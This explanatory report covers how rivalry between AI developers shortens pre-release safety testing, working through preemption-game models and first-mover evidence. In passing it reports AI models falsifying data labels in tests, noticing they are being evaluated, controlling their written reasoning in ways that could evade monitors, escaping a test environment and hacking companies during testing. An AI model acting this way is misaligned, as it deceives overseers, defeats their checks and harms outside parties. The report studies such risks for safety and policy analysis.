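# First-mover advantage and safety testing before AI releases

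## What happens between finishing a model and releasing it

Companies that build advanced AI models test each new one before letting outsiders use it, a step usually called pre-release testing. Testers look for faults in the model's behavior, ways around its safeguards, and dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. A rival may launch first while this testing is under way, so a developer has a commercial reason to stop sooner than it otherwise would. How strong that reason is and what could weaken it are questions for economics as much as for AI safety, because firms in many industries have to choose between finishing a product and releasing it before a competitor does.

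Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build models at or near the highest level of ability. Competition pushes them to shorten the testing window, the time between testers receiving a near-final version of a model and the model's release.

### The steps to a release

A model has no single completion date. Developers save copies, called snapshots, during training and start testing the early ones. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes testing several snapshots, then judging the model's risk from the version intended for release and the trend leading up to it. Some snapshots are "helpful-only" versions without safeguards. Testers need these because a model that refuses questions about viruses will score badly on a virology test even if it could answer them correctly.

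A new model's first users are usually the developer's own staff, who use it to write code and run experiments. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Before the company's staff could use the model, it had to pass alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model then went through a period of restricted internal use before it became widely available inside the company as a coding agent. These checks were new, and other developers may not be as careful. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, who said that models inside the labs "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing".

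The developer also runs its own formal tests. OpenAI's tests of Astra included laboratory biology, hacking, false reports about finished work, and unauthorized purchases on a user's behalf. A large part of the testing is red-teaming, in which testers try to get the model past its safeguards. A trick that works is called a "jailbreak". Much of this work is now automated. OpenAI estimates that one portion of its automated attacks on Astra used about 200,000 hours of AI-chip time, excluding the time needed to run the attacking models.

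Outside evaluators also test the model, often in a near-final version. Astra's evaluators included the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), Apollo Research (a lab that studies deception by AI models), Irregular (a cybersecurity lab), SecureBio (a nonprofit concerned with biological risk) and four private red-teaming organizations. The UK institute also ran cyber tests on another company's model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

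If testers find a problem, the developer has to fix it and somebody has to test again. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) gives dates for one complete round, on a later OpenAI model. SecureBio got access on October 26, 2026 and sent preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI supplied updated launch candidates on November 6, and SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13. OpenAI released the model on November 17, four days after the final report and 22 days after SecureBio first got access.

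The round did find a fault in an early variant. With the outer layer of biological safeguards switched off, the variant rarely refused requests on SecureBio's test of evading DNA screening, the checks meant to stop people from ordering dangerous DNA. Earlier models had refused such requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI provided a variant that refused all of them. Every variant with full production safeguards had also refused them all, so ordinary users would probably never have encountered the fault. But developers use several layers of safeguards because any one can fail, and the early variant almost entirely lacked one of them.

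The company then decides whether to release the model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, the company may not release a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous ability until safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership, which is also responsible for the company's sales, approves or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

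Developers often release models in stages. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, the company gave Astra to a limited set of organizations first and promised it to paying ChatGPT users and software developers over the following days. Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5 is for a small number of trusted partners and has those safeguards lifted. Anthropic notes that customers with early access to Fable 5 also ran their own tests. A limited preview lets a developer enter the market while some testing continues, which makes it less clear when testing ends.

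Developers publish a safety report, called a system card, when they release a model. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes system cards as technical reports on how AI systems are developed, evaluated and deployed. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated the day that model was released, and the Astra card also came out on launch day. Six days later, OpenAI amended the Astra card to explain the limits of its alignment tests. On September 22, nearly three weeks after launch, it corrected health scores that had come from a misconfigured test.

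### What a longer testing window buys

The clearest benefit of more time before release is that it allows tests that would otherwise not happen. The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra could solve much harder mathematics problems than its predecessor without writing out any reasoning, and that it could largely control what its written reasoning revealed. Both abilities could help a model evade a monitor that reads its reasoning. But the institute did not finish testing Astra as an agent on multi-step tasks, so it could say little about whether the model would evade monitors in practice. It also said that limited testing time had reduced the depth of its analysis.

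More testing time can also make a result more informative. Apollo Research had three days with Astra, and high-throughput access to a version with visible reasoning for only two of them. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI reports that Apollo did not regard Astra's low rates of misbehavior as substantial evidence in either direction. The testing period was short, and the model often remarked in its reasoning that it was being evaluated (in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed). Extra days would help with the short testing period, but they would do less about the model recognizing tests unless Apollo used them to build more convincing ones, since the model could still recognize the existing tests however many times they were run.

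Testers also need time to check that they tested the right version. OpenAI asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser without human help. The model succeeded after 29 hours, but experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version. Astra needed 12 more hours to break the official release, so a team with only a day and a half would have had a result for the wrong version. The model being tested can also differ from the one being released. Anthropic took several of its biology scores from an earlier helpful-only snapshot, which it considered representative. That is reasonable if later training changed little, but testers can only be sure by repeating the tests on the final version, which takes more time.

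Each further week tends to buy less than the one before. Suppose a model has 16 faults and testers find half of the remaining ones every week. They find eight in the first week, then four, then two, then one. In general, if there are $N$ faults and testers find a share $p$ of what remains each week, week $t$ yields

$$N\,p\,(1-p)^{t-1}$$

faults, a number that shrinks as $t$ grows. If some faults are harder to find than others, the easy ones go first and the hard ones trickle in over a long time. Developers also tend to drop the tests that they expect to learn least from. Anthropic says that for models that do not push the frontier it may skip costly work such as uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment.

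The decline is probably not smooth, however, because some tests have a minimum length and yield nothing in a shorter window. Cutting the window from one week to three days may rule out a whole kind of test, whereas cutting it from eight weeks to seven may mean missing a few obscure faults.

### The developer's trade-off

At some point, another week of testing costs the developer more than it returns. The developer loses a week's sales and risks a rival launching in the meantime. Testing lowers the chance of releasing something harmful, but the developer has a financial reason to count only the harm it would bear itself, through lawsuits, lost customers and repair work. The rest is an externality, meaning a harm or benefit that falls on people other than the firm that causes it. For example, a hospital might have to rebuild its network after criminals attack it with the developer's AI model.

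A model can harm outsiders even before its release. Gioino recounts how OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and how Anthropic's Claude models hacked three companies during testing.

Made-up numbers show how the incentive goes wrong. Suppose one more week of testing would prevent $10 million of expected harm, of which $2 million would fall on the developer, and suppose the delay would cost the developer $5 million. The developer releases now, although everyone taken together would be $5 million better off if it waited. (This ignores what users lose by waiting. Delay also keeps a useful tool from people who would do good with it, including those who find and repair security flaws, so the right amount of testing is not simply "more".)

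No rival has entered this calculation yet. Once there is one, a few more terms are useful:

- The leader is the firm that releases first, and the follower is the firm that releases after it. If one developer launches on September 3 and a second launches a similar model on September 17, the first is the leader.
- First-mover advantage is the extra profit or market share that a firm gets because it released before its rivals, for instance from customers who build their software around its model in those two weeks and never switch.
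- An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone, as when every driver keeps to the right because everyone else does.

Competition to release first can lead to an equilibrium that is bad for every developer. Suppose two developers would each like to test for four weeks, but either could win most of the market by releasing after three. Four weeks each is then not an equilibrium, and neither is three weeks each if releasing after two would again win the market. They might end up at one week each, where the harm to a developer from faults in an even earlier release would outweigh the benefit of being first. Neither could then gain by changing its own release date alone, although both would have preferred to test for four weeks.

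Fortune (2025) reported criticism of a clause in OpenAI's framework that lets the company adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The clause applies after a rival has launched. Preemption, which means releasing earlier than one would like in order to be ahead, happens before anyone has launched and can be triggered merely by expecting a rival's release.

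### Racing to build and racing to release

The term "AI race" covers several things that can speed up or slow down separately. One is the race to train more capable models, which OpenAI slowed in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) on the latest models that it intended to deploy, and a longer hold on its largest planned training run. Such a pause delays later models but does not necessarily give testers more time with the current one.

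Developers racing to release a model shorten the time between a near-final version and its launch. OpenAI has reportedly cut its testing time in this way. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company held back parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested protections, so developers do sometimes wait even when rivals are close.

A company can also cut the staff or computing power it gives to safety without moving its launch date. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models during training and evaluation takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. A company could also add computing power and fit more testing into the same period, since automated attackers can run in parallel. The number of days in a testing period is therefore only a rough guide to how much testing took place. Some steps are hard to shorten,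 though, because outside evaluators have to interpret their findings and the developer has to fix the model and hand it back.

The subject here is the race to release, so training speed and safety budgets matter only where they change the launch date or what testers can do before it. The first question is when rivalry shortens testing, since a developer may feel no pressure if its competitor is distant or it has little to gain from being first. The next questions are how much being first is worth and how long the advantage lasts, and then which promises between developers or public rules would change the outcome.

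## How the threat of being beaten brings a release forward

When each developer gains by releasing just before the other, as in the four-week example, economists call the situation a preemption game. They worked out the basic theory in the 1980s, mostly to explain when firms install new machinery. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) applied it to AI models. Qi's example is simple enough to work through in full, and it shows even a tiny advantage from being first bringing the release forward by a lot. One of Qi's conclusions is wrong by the paper's own numbers, and the size of the effect depends heavily on an assumption about how customers behave.

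### One firm with no rival

Even a developer with no competitors has to decide when to stop improving its model and start selling it. In *Innovation in a generalized timing game*, Smirnov and Wait (2013) describe a trade-off between launching early, which brings in money sooner and for longer, and launching later, which brings a better product. Money that arrives later is worth less to the developer, and the discount rate measures how fast its value falls. At a discount rate of 0.1, income loses roughly 10% of its present value for each unit of time the developer waits for it.

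In Qi's example, a model that has been in development for time $t$ has quality

$$q(t) = 1 - e^{-t}.$$

Quality starts at 0 and climbs toward 1, quickly at first and then more slowly. It reaches 0.63 after one unit of time, 0.86 after two and 0.95 after three. A firm with the whole market to itself earns, in present value,

$$V(t) = e^{-0.1t}\,(1 - e^{-t}),$$

where the first factor is the discount for waiting and the second is the quality of the product.

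The firm should keep working as long as the percentage growth rate of quality exceeds the discount rate. Quality grows at 58% per unit of time at $t = 1$, 16% at $t = 2$ and 5% at $t = 3$, so waiting is still worthwhile at $t = 2$ but not at $t = 3$. The growth rate falls to the discount rate at $t = \ln 11$, or about 2.40. A lone firm releases then, with a quality of 0.91 and a profit of 0.715.

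The units are arbitrary, so only the proportions between dates are meaningful. Time is measured from the start of development, well before anyone tests a near-final version. "Quality" covers both safety and usefulness, because Qi assumes that a better-developed model does less harm.

### Adding a rival

Now suppose a second firm is developing an equally good model at the same speed. Qi assumes that the first firm to release gets a share $\alpha$ of the market forever and the other gets the rest. If they release at the same moment, they split the market evenly. Take $\alpha = 0.7$.

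If both firms plan to release at 2.40, each expects half of 0.715, or 0.358. But a firm that releases a moment earlier has practically the same product and gets 70% of the market, which is worth 0.501. Its rival knows this too and would rather release a moment before that. Each step earlier barely lowers quality and wins the larger share, so neither firm can safely plan on 2.40 or on any date slightly before it.

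The undercutting does stop eventually, because losing the race is not worthless. A firm that has already lost has no reason to hurry. It can go back to the lone firm's calculation, release at 2.40 and collect 30% of 0.715, which is 0.215. Leading is attractive only as long as it pays more than that:

| Date of the first release | Quality at that date | Leader earns | Follower earns |
|---|---|---|---|
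| 2.40 | 0.91 | 0.501 | 0.215 |
| 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.400 | 0.215 |
| 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.262 | 0.215 |
| 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.215 | 0.215 |
| 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.176 | 0.215 |

(The follower's figure in the top row assumes that it releases just after the leader.) At 0.50 leading still pays better, so a firm that expected its rival to move then would move sooner. At 0.30 the model is so poor that each firm would rather let the other go first. The lead therefore goes to whoever moves at 0.38, the date $t^*$ that solves

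$$\alpha\,V(t^*) = (1-\alpha)\,V(2.40).$$

This is an instance of a general result. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, studied two firms deciding when to adopt a technology whose cost falls over time, so that waiting makes adoption cheaper where Qi's waiting makes the product better. They showed that the threat of preemption equalizes the two firms' rents, meaning the profits that the opportunity brings them. The reasoning is the same as in the table. If leading paid more than following, the firm that expected to follow would jump in a little earlier, and this continues until there is no extra profit left to fight over. (Rent equalization does not carry over to larger groups of firms in general.)

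First-mover advantage therefore doesn't benefit the winner. Competing to be first leaves Qi's firms with profits of 0.215 each, 40% less than the 0.358 they could have earned by waiting until 2.40 and splitting the market. The leader also ends up with a much worse product.

### Why a small advantage is enough

A 70–30 split is a large advantage, and one might expect a smaller one to do correspondingly less damage. Solving the same equation for other shares shows otherwise:

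| Share of the first to release | Date of the first release | Quality | Each firm's profit, compared with waiting and splitting evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.40 | 0.91 | 100% |
| 50.1% | 2.14 | 0.88 | 99.8% |
| 51% | 1.67 | 0.81 | 98% |
| 55% | 1.05 | 0.65 | 90% |
| 60% | 0.72 | 0.51 | 80% |
| 70% | 0.38 | 0.32 | 60% |

With a 51–49 split, being first is worth very little, yet the first release comes 30% sooner than a lone firm's would. This happens because a lone firm's profit changes little around its best release date, 2.40. Releasing at 2.00 instead lowers profit by only about 1%, since earlier income almost makes up for the lower quality. But a firm gets the whole larger share by releasing even a moment before its rival. A 51% share is 4% larger than a 49% share, so the firms keep undercutting each other's dates until releasing early lowers profit by 4%, which happens at 1.67.

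Close to the best release date, the loss from releasing early grows roughly with the square of the time given up, so releasing twice as early loses about four times as much. Releasing slightly early therefore loses nearly nothing. The same relationship means that shrinking the first-mover advantage reduces the time given up less than proportionally. Cutting the advantage from one percentage point to 0.1 reduces that time by only about two-thirds.

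At 51%, each firm loses only 2% of its profit, but outsiders may suffer much more. Qi sets the harm from a release at $(1-q)^2$, so an unfinished model does disproportionate damage. Moving the release time from 2.40 to 1.67 raises that harm more than fourfold. If this is roughly right, developers could be in a race that reduces their profits too little for them to bother stopping, while most of the harm falls on everyone else.

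Qi also calculates the best release date for society, counting the value of the two products minus the harm they do. That date is 2.64, only slightly later than the lone firm's 2.40. In this example, then, most of the gap between the rivals' date and the best date comes from rivalry, and relatively little from firms ignoring harm to others. But this depends on how heavily harm is weighted. With a weight ten times as large, the best date moves to about 3.29, and a lone firm would also release much too early.

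*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) offers an argument in the other direction. It treats AI releases as a preemption game in which firms decide how often to bring out a new model, and finds that competing firms release more often than a cartel would. A planner would release more often still, because much of the value of a new model goes to people other than its developer. This comparison depends on those uncaptured benefits and not on harm, so it does not refute Qi. It does show that a release can come earlier than the firms would jointly choose without being too early for society. Concluding that it is too early for society requires an estimate of the harm.

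### One firm leads and the other waits

Qi concludes that both firms release at 0.38, but this cannot be an equilibrium given the payoffs in the paper. Two firms that release together at 0.38 split the market, and each gets only 0.153, half the value of such an early product. Either could get 0.215 by letting the other release first and waiting until 2.40. So only one firm releases at 0.38, and the other waits until 2.40. Likewise, in Qi's own analysis of firms that develop at different speeds, the faster firm releases first and the slower one follows at the date it would have chosen alone.

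If the firms are identical, it is less obvious which one should lead. Each would like to wait slightly past 0.38, since the payoff from leading keeps rising, and moves only because waiting would mean losing the lead. But if both move at once, they get the worst available result. Steg (2016) examined this problem in *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time* by dividing time into short periods. In the equilibrium where both firms follow the same strategy, each moves with some probability in every period once leading has become worthwhile. As the periods get shorter, the outcome approaches the one Fudenberg and Tirole described, in which one firm moves when leading and following have equal payoffs, and each firm is equally likely to be the one that moves.

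The correction makes the outcome considerably less bad. On Qi's measure of social welfare, two releases at 0.38 are worth −0.59, so the world would be better off with neither. One release at 0.38 and another at 2.40 come to about +0.06, which is still far below the best possible 0.71. (The measure gives both products equal weight. Giving the early one its 70% of the market would bring the total back to slightly below zero.)

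It also undermines Qi's prediction that releases will cluster, which Qi considers confirmed by the four frontier models that came out in November 2025. If one firm leads at 0.38 and the other follows at 2.40, the model predicts a long gap between their releases. Releases that come close together therefore need another explanation, such as the one in Fudenberg and Tirole's work.

### When both firms hold back

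Fudenberg and Tirole found that if the gain from preemption is small enough, there is also an equilibrium without a race, in which both firms wait and adopt the technology together at a late date. Neither adopts earlier, because the most it could earn by leading is less than it gets by waiting.

*Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty* (Steg, 2015) gives profit figures that produce each outcome, and the adoption dates can be calculated from them. Suppose the discount rate is 2% a year and the cost of adopting starts at 1 and falls by 8% a year. A firm earns nothing before it adopts, 0.03 a year while it is the only adopter, and 0.012 a year once both have adopted. The follower should then adopt in year 26.5. A leader with no fear of preemption would adopt in year 15.1, have more than 11 years alone and earn a total of 0.358. Since both firms want to lead, each tries to adopt before the other,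 which brings the first adoption forward to year 7.2, when leading and following are both worth 0.283.

With two figures changed, both firms earn 0.006 a year until one adopts, and a firm that has adopted alone earns 0.022 a year instead of 0.03. Leading is now less attractive, because the leader gives up existing profits and gains less from its time alone. A leader can earn at most 0.410, by adopting in year 22.9, while each firm earns 0.419 if both wait until year 35.2 and adopt together. Neither firm gains by adopting earlier on its own, so waiting is an equilibrium. Racing is also an equilibrium, with the first adoption in year 13.1 and about 0.352 for each firm, so the firms could still race if each expected the other to.

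In this example, a firm that sees its rival adopt after year 26.5 immediately adopts too. A firm that leads after that point gets no time as the only adopter and only brings forward a date that both firms would have preferred to be later. So Hendricks (1992), in *Reputations in the adoption of a new technology*, expects both firms to adopt late and together when a follower's best response does not involve a long delay.

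A developer with a finished model is in much the same position as a firm after year 26.5. If its rival launches, it can respond at once, and the rival knows this. On September 1, 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1, and OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra would follow soon. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that Astra had finished training some time earlier, according to *Anthropic发新模型，OpenAI同日预告新品将安全优先* (2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经. Astra came out two days later. Three weeks after that, the two companies released cheaper versions of their flagship models within hours of each other, as Nolan reported in *What AI slowdown?* (2026). *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* puts Anthropic's median frontier release one week after a rival's.

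These quick replies make it plausible that some leads are too short to be worth much. They do not show that the companies were holding back, because two firms racing at full speed from similar starting points might also finish within days of each other. Waiting also works only if each developer knows that its rival is ready. If OpenAI had a finished model and nobody outside knew, Anthropic might expect a lead of several months and rush to get it.

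Uncertainty about a rival can also delay a release. Hendricks considers firms that suspect their competitor may be an "imitator", able to follow but not to go first. If one firm lets the date pass when a race would have led it to move, the other starts to think it is facing an imitator and can safely wait. This gives a firm that could go first a reason to pose as an imitator. In equilibrium, neither firm moves for a while, then each picks a random time, and the firm with the earlier time leads.

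How long this pause lasts depends on what happens to the follower's profit as the leader waits. Suppose that once leading starts to pay, the leader's profit rises in a straight line at rate $a$ and the follower's at rate $b$. If the chance of facing an imitator is $q$, nobody moves for the first

$$q^{(a-b)/a}$$

of the period up to the leader's best date. When the follower's profit rises 90% as fast as the leader's, a 1% chance is enough to keep both firms still for 63% of the period. But in Qi's example the follower's profit does not rise at all, because it always gets 30% of the same amount. There, even a 10% chance that the rival would never go first only moves the earliest release from 0.38 to about 0.45.

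Hendricks supports the idea with laboratory games run by McKelvey and Palfrey. In theory, the first player should end the game immediately, but this happened in only 37 of 662 games. The players behaved as if they saw a small chance that their opponent would never move first. AI companies may behave differently from people playing for small stakes in a laboratory, but the result suggests that the pure race is a poor guide to what people do when they are unsure about each other.

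### Firms that commit to a date

Fudenberg and Tirole were responding to Reinganum's *On the diffusion of new technology* (1981), which also studied two firms facing a technology whose cost falls over time. In her model, the firms choose their adoption dates at the outset and stick to them. They adopt at different dates and the earlier one earns more, because there is no race to adopt first that would equalize their profits.

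When dates are fixed in advance, a firm does not gain by picking a date just before its rival's, as Steg's first set of figures shows. One firm adopts in year 15.1 and earns a profit of 0.358, while the other adopts in year 26.5 and earns 0.283. If the later firm moved its date to just before year 15.1, its rival would still adopt in year 15.1, having committed to that date. The later firm would be alone for only a moment, and its profit would fall to about 0.222. If the rival were free to react, it would put off its own adoption until year 26.5. Preempting it would then be profitable, because the firm that moved first would have more than 11 years alone.

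Hoppe (2002) points out in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* that committing in advance is equivalent to never finding out what the other firm has done. AI developers learn of a rival's launch within minutes and can change their own plans the same day, since a published launch date is seldom binding. In this respect, Fudenberg and Tirole's version fits them better.

Even if the firms in Qi's model committed to fixed release dates, each would still gain by choosing a date just before its rival's, because the first to release gets 70% of the market however short its lead. In Reinganum's model, by contrast, the leader profits from how long it is alone in the market, so beating a committed rival by a moment is worth almost nothing.

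### What the AI example leaves out

Qi assumes that firms know exactly how good their models will be at every date. A real developer might discover only after launch that its model has a serious fault or that nobody wants it, and its rival can learn from the result. Hoppe describes a model in which the first adoption reveals to both firms whether a technology is good. If success is likely enough, the firms still race to be first. Below a certain probability of success, each firm prefers to let the other try the technology first, and the race becomes a waiting game. Both firms' profits jump when the probability falls below that threshold, because they no longer sacrifice profit to adopt early.

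In Qi's model, the harm from a failed launch also reduces social welfare but not the firms' profits. Counting the harm that a developer itself suffers would make an early release less attractive. But *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) shows that a disaster that hurts both firms equally can have no effect on a firm's choice between leading and following.

The result depends most on the assumption that market share is permanent. In the corrected equilibrium, the leader's product has a quality of 0.32, and the follower eventually releases one with a quality of 0.91. Customers can see that the second product is almost three times as good, yet 70% of the market stays with the first one forever. Some customers do stay with a supplier out of habit or because switching is expensive, but it seems unlikely that so many would never switch.

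Dutta, Lach and Rustichini (1993), in *Better Late than Early*, let profits depend on the difference in quality between the two products. A race is still possible, but so is what they call a maturation equilibrium, in which one firm enters early with a simple product, at the date that suits it best, while the other keeps developing and eventually earns more. In their worked example, this happens when customers differ enough in how much they care about quality. But Hoppe reports a later finding, on a version of this model, that the firms always race to be first if improving quality takes time but no money, and that waiting replaces the race only when development is expensive enough. It is not obvious which case applies to AI, because building a frontier model is expensive, but the developer has already spent most of that money by the time testers receive a near-final version.

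Taken literally, fixed shares also imply far more haste than developers show. In Qi's example, a lone firm whose model has a quality of 0.8 when testing begins would spend another 0.79 units of time testing and improving it. If the firm had a rival and the first mover's share were above about 51.2%, at least one of them would release immediately without testing. Yet OpenAI says it held back parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release for several weeks, and SecureBio first got access to that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, 22 days before its release. Either being first is worth very little, or something missing from the example is slowing developers down.

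One candidate is that the leader's share depends on how long it is alone. Smirnov and Wait use a rule of this kind, in which a leader that is ahead by time $d$ gets a share of

$$s(d) = 1 - 0.5\,e^{-d/2}.$$

A firm gets 50% if it is ahead by a moment, about 70% if it is ahead by one unit of time, and 82% if it is ahead by two. This seems closer to how customers behave, since they need time to try a product and build their work around it.

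If this rule replaces the fixed 70% in Qi's example, the follower loses customers with any delay, so it no longer waits until 2.40. If the leader releases before 0.98, the follower releases at 0.98, and if the leader releases later than that, the follower releases at once. A firm that released first at 2.00 would therefore get half the market with a slightly worse product and earn less than it would by waiting. Both firms releasing at 2.40, the date a lone firm would choose, becomes an equilibrium, with a profit of 0.358 each. This remains an equilibrium if customers settle in ten times as slowly or twice as fast.

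The firms could still race to release early under this rule, with the first release at about 0.47 and a profit of about 0.22 for each firm. Both would prefer to wait, and waiting is now stable if each expects the other to wait. But this requires both firms to have equally good models and be ready to launch immediately. A developer whose rival needs another three months can still count on having the market to itself for that time.

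## What being first is worth and how long it lasts

Real customers can leave, unlike those in Qi's example, so the value of releasing first depends on what keeps them from switching once a second model is available.

Most data on AI markets don't separate first-mover advantage from the benefit of having a better model, which a developer would get even if it launched last.

### What the leader might gain

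*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* suggests that a leader's advantage tends to shrink rather than grow, even though the leader sees real conversations with its model before its rival does and can use the failures it finds to train the next one. The paper followed 22 developers from March 2024 to October 2026 and identified 47 occasions when a developer's own release sharply improved its position relative to the five leading developers. The average gain was 0.51 standard deviations on a scale of ability built from test scores, of which 0.33 remained after six months and 0.20 after a year. The best available model improved by about 1.03 standard deviations a year, so the average gain equalled about six months of progress, and a little over two months of that was left a year later.

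These estimates are rough. The results for larger jumps alone are consistent with leads that don't fade at all. But the estimates don't suggest that leads grow, and an established developer that launches a week or two early gains few conversations compared with those it already has from older models.

A developer can also use its best model to write code and run experiments for the next one. If better models speed up research, a small lead could turn into a large one. In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), an essay on competition between the US and China, the law professors Arbel and Tokson doubt that such a lead would last. They argue that returns to scale in AI diminish and that hardware and electricity would become bottlenecks. Their argument isn't decisive, because the scaling laws they cite describe how much models improve with more computing power if methods stay the same, and a model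 that does research could improve the methods. Also, if two developers are on the same accelerating path three months apart, the difference between their models grows even though the time between them stays the same.

More important for pre-release testing, a company can gain this advantage without releasing the model. Staff can use the model once it passes the company's internal checks, while outside evaluators are still testing it. If anything, the advantage is a reason to launch later, because rivals can learn more from a model once they can use it.

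Switching costs are a more direct reason to launch early. A business that has built a product around one model has written instructions for it, connected it to other software and learned where it makes mistakes, and would have to repeat much of this work to switch to another. *State of AI* (2026) looked for signs that users stay with a model on OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to models from many developers, by tracking groups who had started using a model in the same month. Most users soon stopped using the model, but about 40% of those who took up Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 were still using it in the fifth month, a substantially higher share than among those who started later.

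The study's explanation is that these models were the first to do some valuable task well enough, and that their users built around them and stopped looking for alternatives. This is plausible, but the study inferred those tasks from users' loyalty rather than observing them. People who adopt a model at launch may also be heavier users. And the study counted users as retained if they came back at all during a month, even if they did most of their work with another model by then. Even if the explanation is right, the advantage goes to the first model that can do the task, so if no rival can do it yet, a developer that tests for two more weeks loses little more than two weeks of sales.

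Reputation might hold customers even where switching is easy. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) reports that customers on the OpenRouter marketplace used Claude 3.7 Sonnet more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though Claude was more expensive and scored lower on a coding test. Claude cost $3 per million tokens (the fragments of text by which developers charge) and scored 60%, while Gemini cost $1.25 and scored 73%. Customers might have trusted the brand, relied on coding tools built around Claude, or valued something the test did not measure. Gemini had also been on the marketplace for only a few weeks, at first with limits on its use.

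An early launch may also impress investors. Developers need their money because they have to pay to train a model before they can sell it. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* calculates that a frontier model would need annualized revenue of roughly $0.3 billion to $3 billion within a month of launch to pay for its training run. It is hard to tell how much investors care about launch order, because the company that launches first may also have the better model.

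### What the follower gains

*Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) lists four advantages of later firms, taken from a 1988 review by Lieberman and Montgomery. Later firms can copy at lower cost, they can benefit when technology changes or when customers' needs change, and the leader may be slow to respond.

Copying is quick in AI. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and kept its methods secret. But as Arbel and Tokson point out, competitors now knew that the approach worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. A follower can also train its model on the answers of the leader's model, a method called distillation. According to their essay, Anthropic has documented distillation campaigns by three Chinese companies that ran more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000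 fraudulent accounts.

The gap that imitators have to close has also narrowed. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* estimates that the best model with downloadable weights was 0.76 standard deviations behind the frontier in early 2024 and 0.39 behind in May 2026. At the frontier's average rate of progress, the lag fell from about nine months to between four and five. But cheaper alternatives do not take the whole market. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models of similar measured ability, yet consistently handled less than 30% of the tokens on OpenRouter.

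A follower can also learn from the leader's mistakes and may avoid a failed launch. On OpenRouter, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick never won a loyal group of users, even among the people who tried them first. *State of AI* concludes that a model has one brief chance to win such users, while people see it as a leading model. If so, a developer that rushes out a disappointing version may waste that chance. DeepSeek's models are a partial exception, since some users left and later came back.

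Most of these gains from imitation take months. A developer whose model is in final testing can't rebuild it around a rival's idea in two weeks, although it might block a jailbreak that people have just used on the rival's model. Imitation therefore shortens the leader's advantage more than it encourages anyone to wait another week before launching.

### Pioneers in other markets

Marketing research in the 1980s suggested that being first was worth a great deal. Many of the studies used PIMS, a database in which companies described their own businesses. In that database, pioneers had an average market share of 29%, and 70% of market leaders were pioneers. Research on another database found that the second firm to enter a market had 71% of the first firm's market share, and the third firm had 58%.

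Golder and Tellis saw two problems with this. Both databases left out firms that had failed. PIMS also asked each company whether it was "one of the pioneers", and 52% said they were. A successful firm might easily believe this if the real pioneer had vanished decades earlier.

So they went back to old magazines and books, looking especially for accounts written when each market was new. They used 450 articles and 125 books to study about 500 brands in 50 product categories, and identified the first firm to sell the product in 36 of the categories. They also looked at "early leaders", the firms that sold most when the market began to grow quickly.

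| | Pioneers in PIMS | Pioneers in the historical records | Early leaders in the historical records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | Left out | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 29% | 10% | 28% |
| Still led the market | Almost half | 11% | More than half |

Forgotten failures account for about half of the gap in market share, since surviving pioneers had an average share of 19%. In the 16 categories that began after the Second World War, the typical pioneer led for five years. On average, early leaders entered 13 years after the pioneers. For example, one earlier study had treated Miller Lite as the first light beer, but Trommer's Red Letter had gone on sale 14 years earlier.

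The categories were not a random sample, and the results depend on how each market is defined. Xerox was a late entrant among makers of copying machines, but it could be considered the pioneer of a narrower market for plain-paper copiers. Still, some of these choices worked against the finding. One group consisted of seven categories with a famous pioneer, and even there the true pioneer led in only two.

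AI seems to be the kind of market in which pioneers do badly. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage*, which also covers 36 categories, found that pioneers had lower market shares and failed more often where later entrants could use much better technology. Pioneers also did worse where customers cared more about quality. Shankar, Carpenter and Krishnamurthi (1998), in *Late Mover Advantage*, give the example of Gillette, which overtook the razor pioneer, Star, by continuing to innovate.

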